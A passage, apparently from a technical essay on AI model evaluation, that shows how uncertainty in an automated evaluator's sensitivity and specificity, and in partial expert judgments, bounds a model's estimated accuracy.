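| 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0 |

The highest possible accuracy, with perfect specificity, is 0.67. The true accuracy could therefore be only slightly above the old estimate of 0.625, but it could be well below it. If sensitivity could also be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, a specificity between 0.70 and 0.95 would allow accuracies from 0.46 to 0.69.

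The range should come from evidence about how much evaluators change between models. On Li's coding tasks, false acceptance was up to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents. A rise of that size would reduce the invented evaluator's specificity to 0.64 and the accuracy to 0.44. A narrower range would be justified only if there were reason to think that this evaluator varies less between models than Li's judges did.

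A team can also work backwards from its decision. If the new model must have an accuracy of at least 0.55, it meets that requirement only if the evaluator's specificity is at least 0.77. The team may be unable to estimate the specificity, but it can ask whether anyone would confidently rule out a fall from 0.90 to below 0.77. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar analysis for ANCHOR, to find when unrecorded preferences would reverse a comparison. In the earlier example, a hidden bias of 0.45 would be enough to reverse it, which is the bias of a judge that chooses the new model 61% of the time when people have no preference.

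Bounds also help when experts can judge only some of the outputs. Suppose they are confident about 70 of 100 randomly chosen outputs and find 45 of those good. The sample accuracy is then between 45%, if the other 30 are all bad, and 75%, if they are all good. Leaving out those 30 would give 64%, but they are the difficult outputs, where the new model is most likely to have made unnoticed mistakes.
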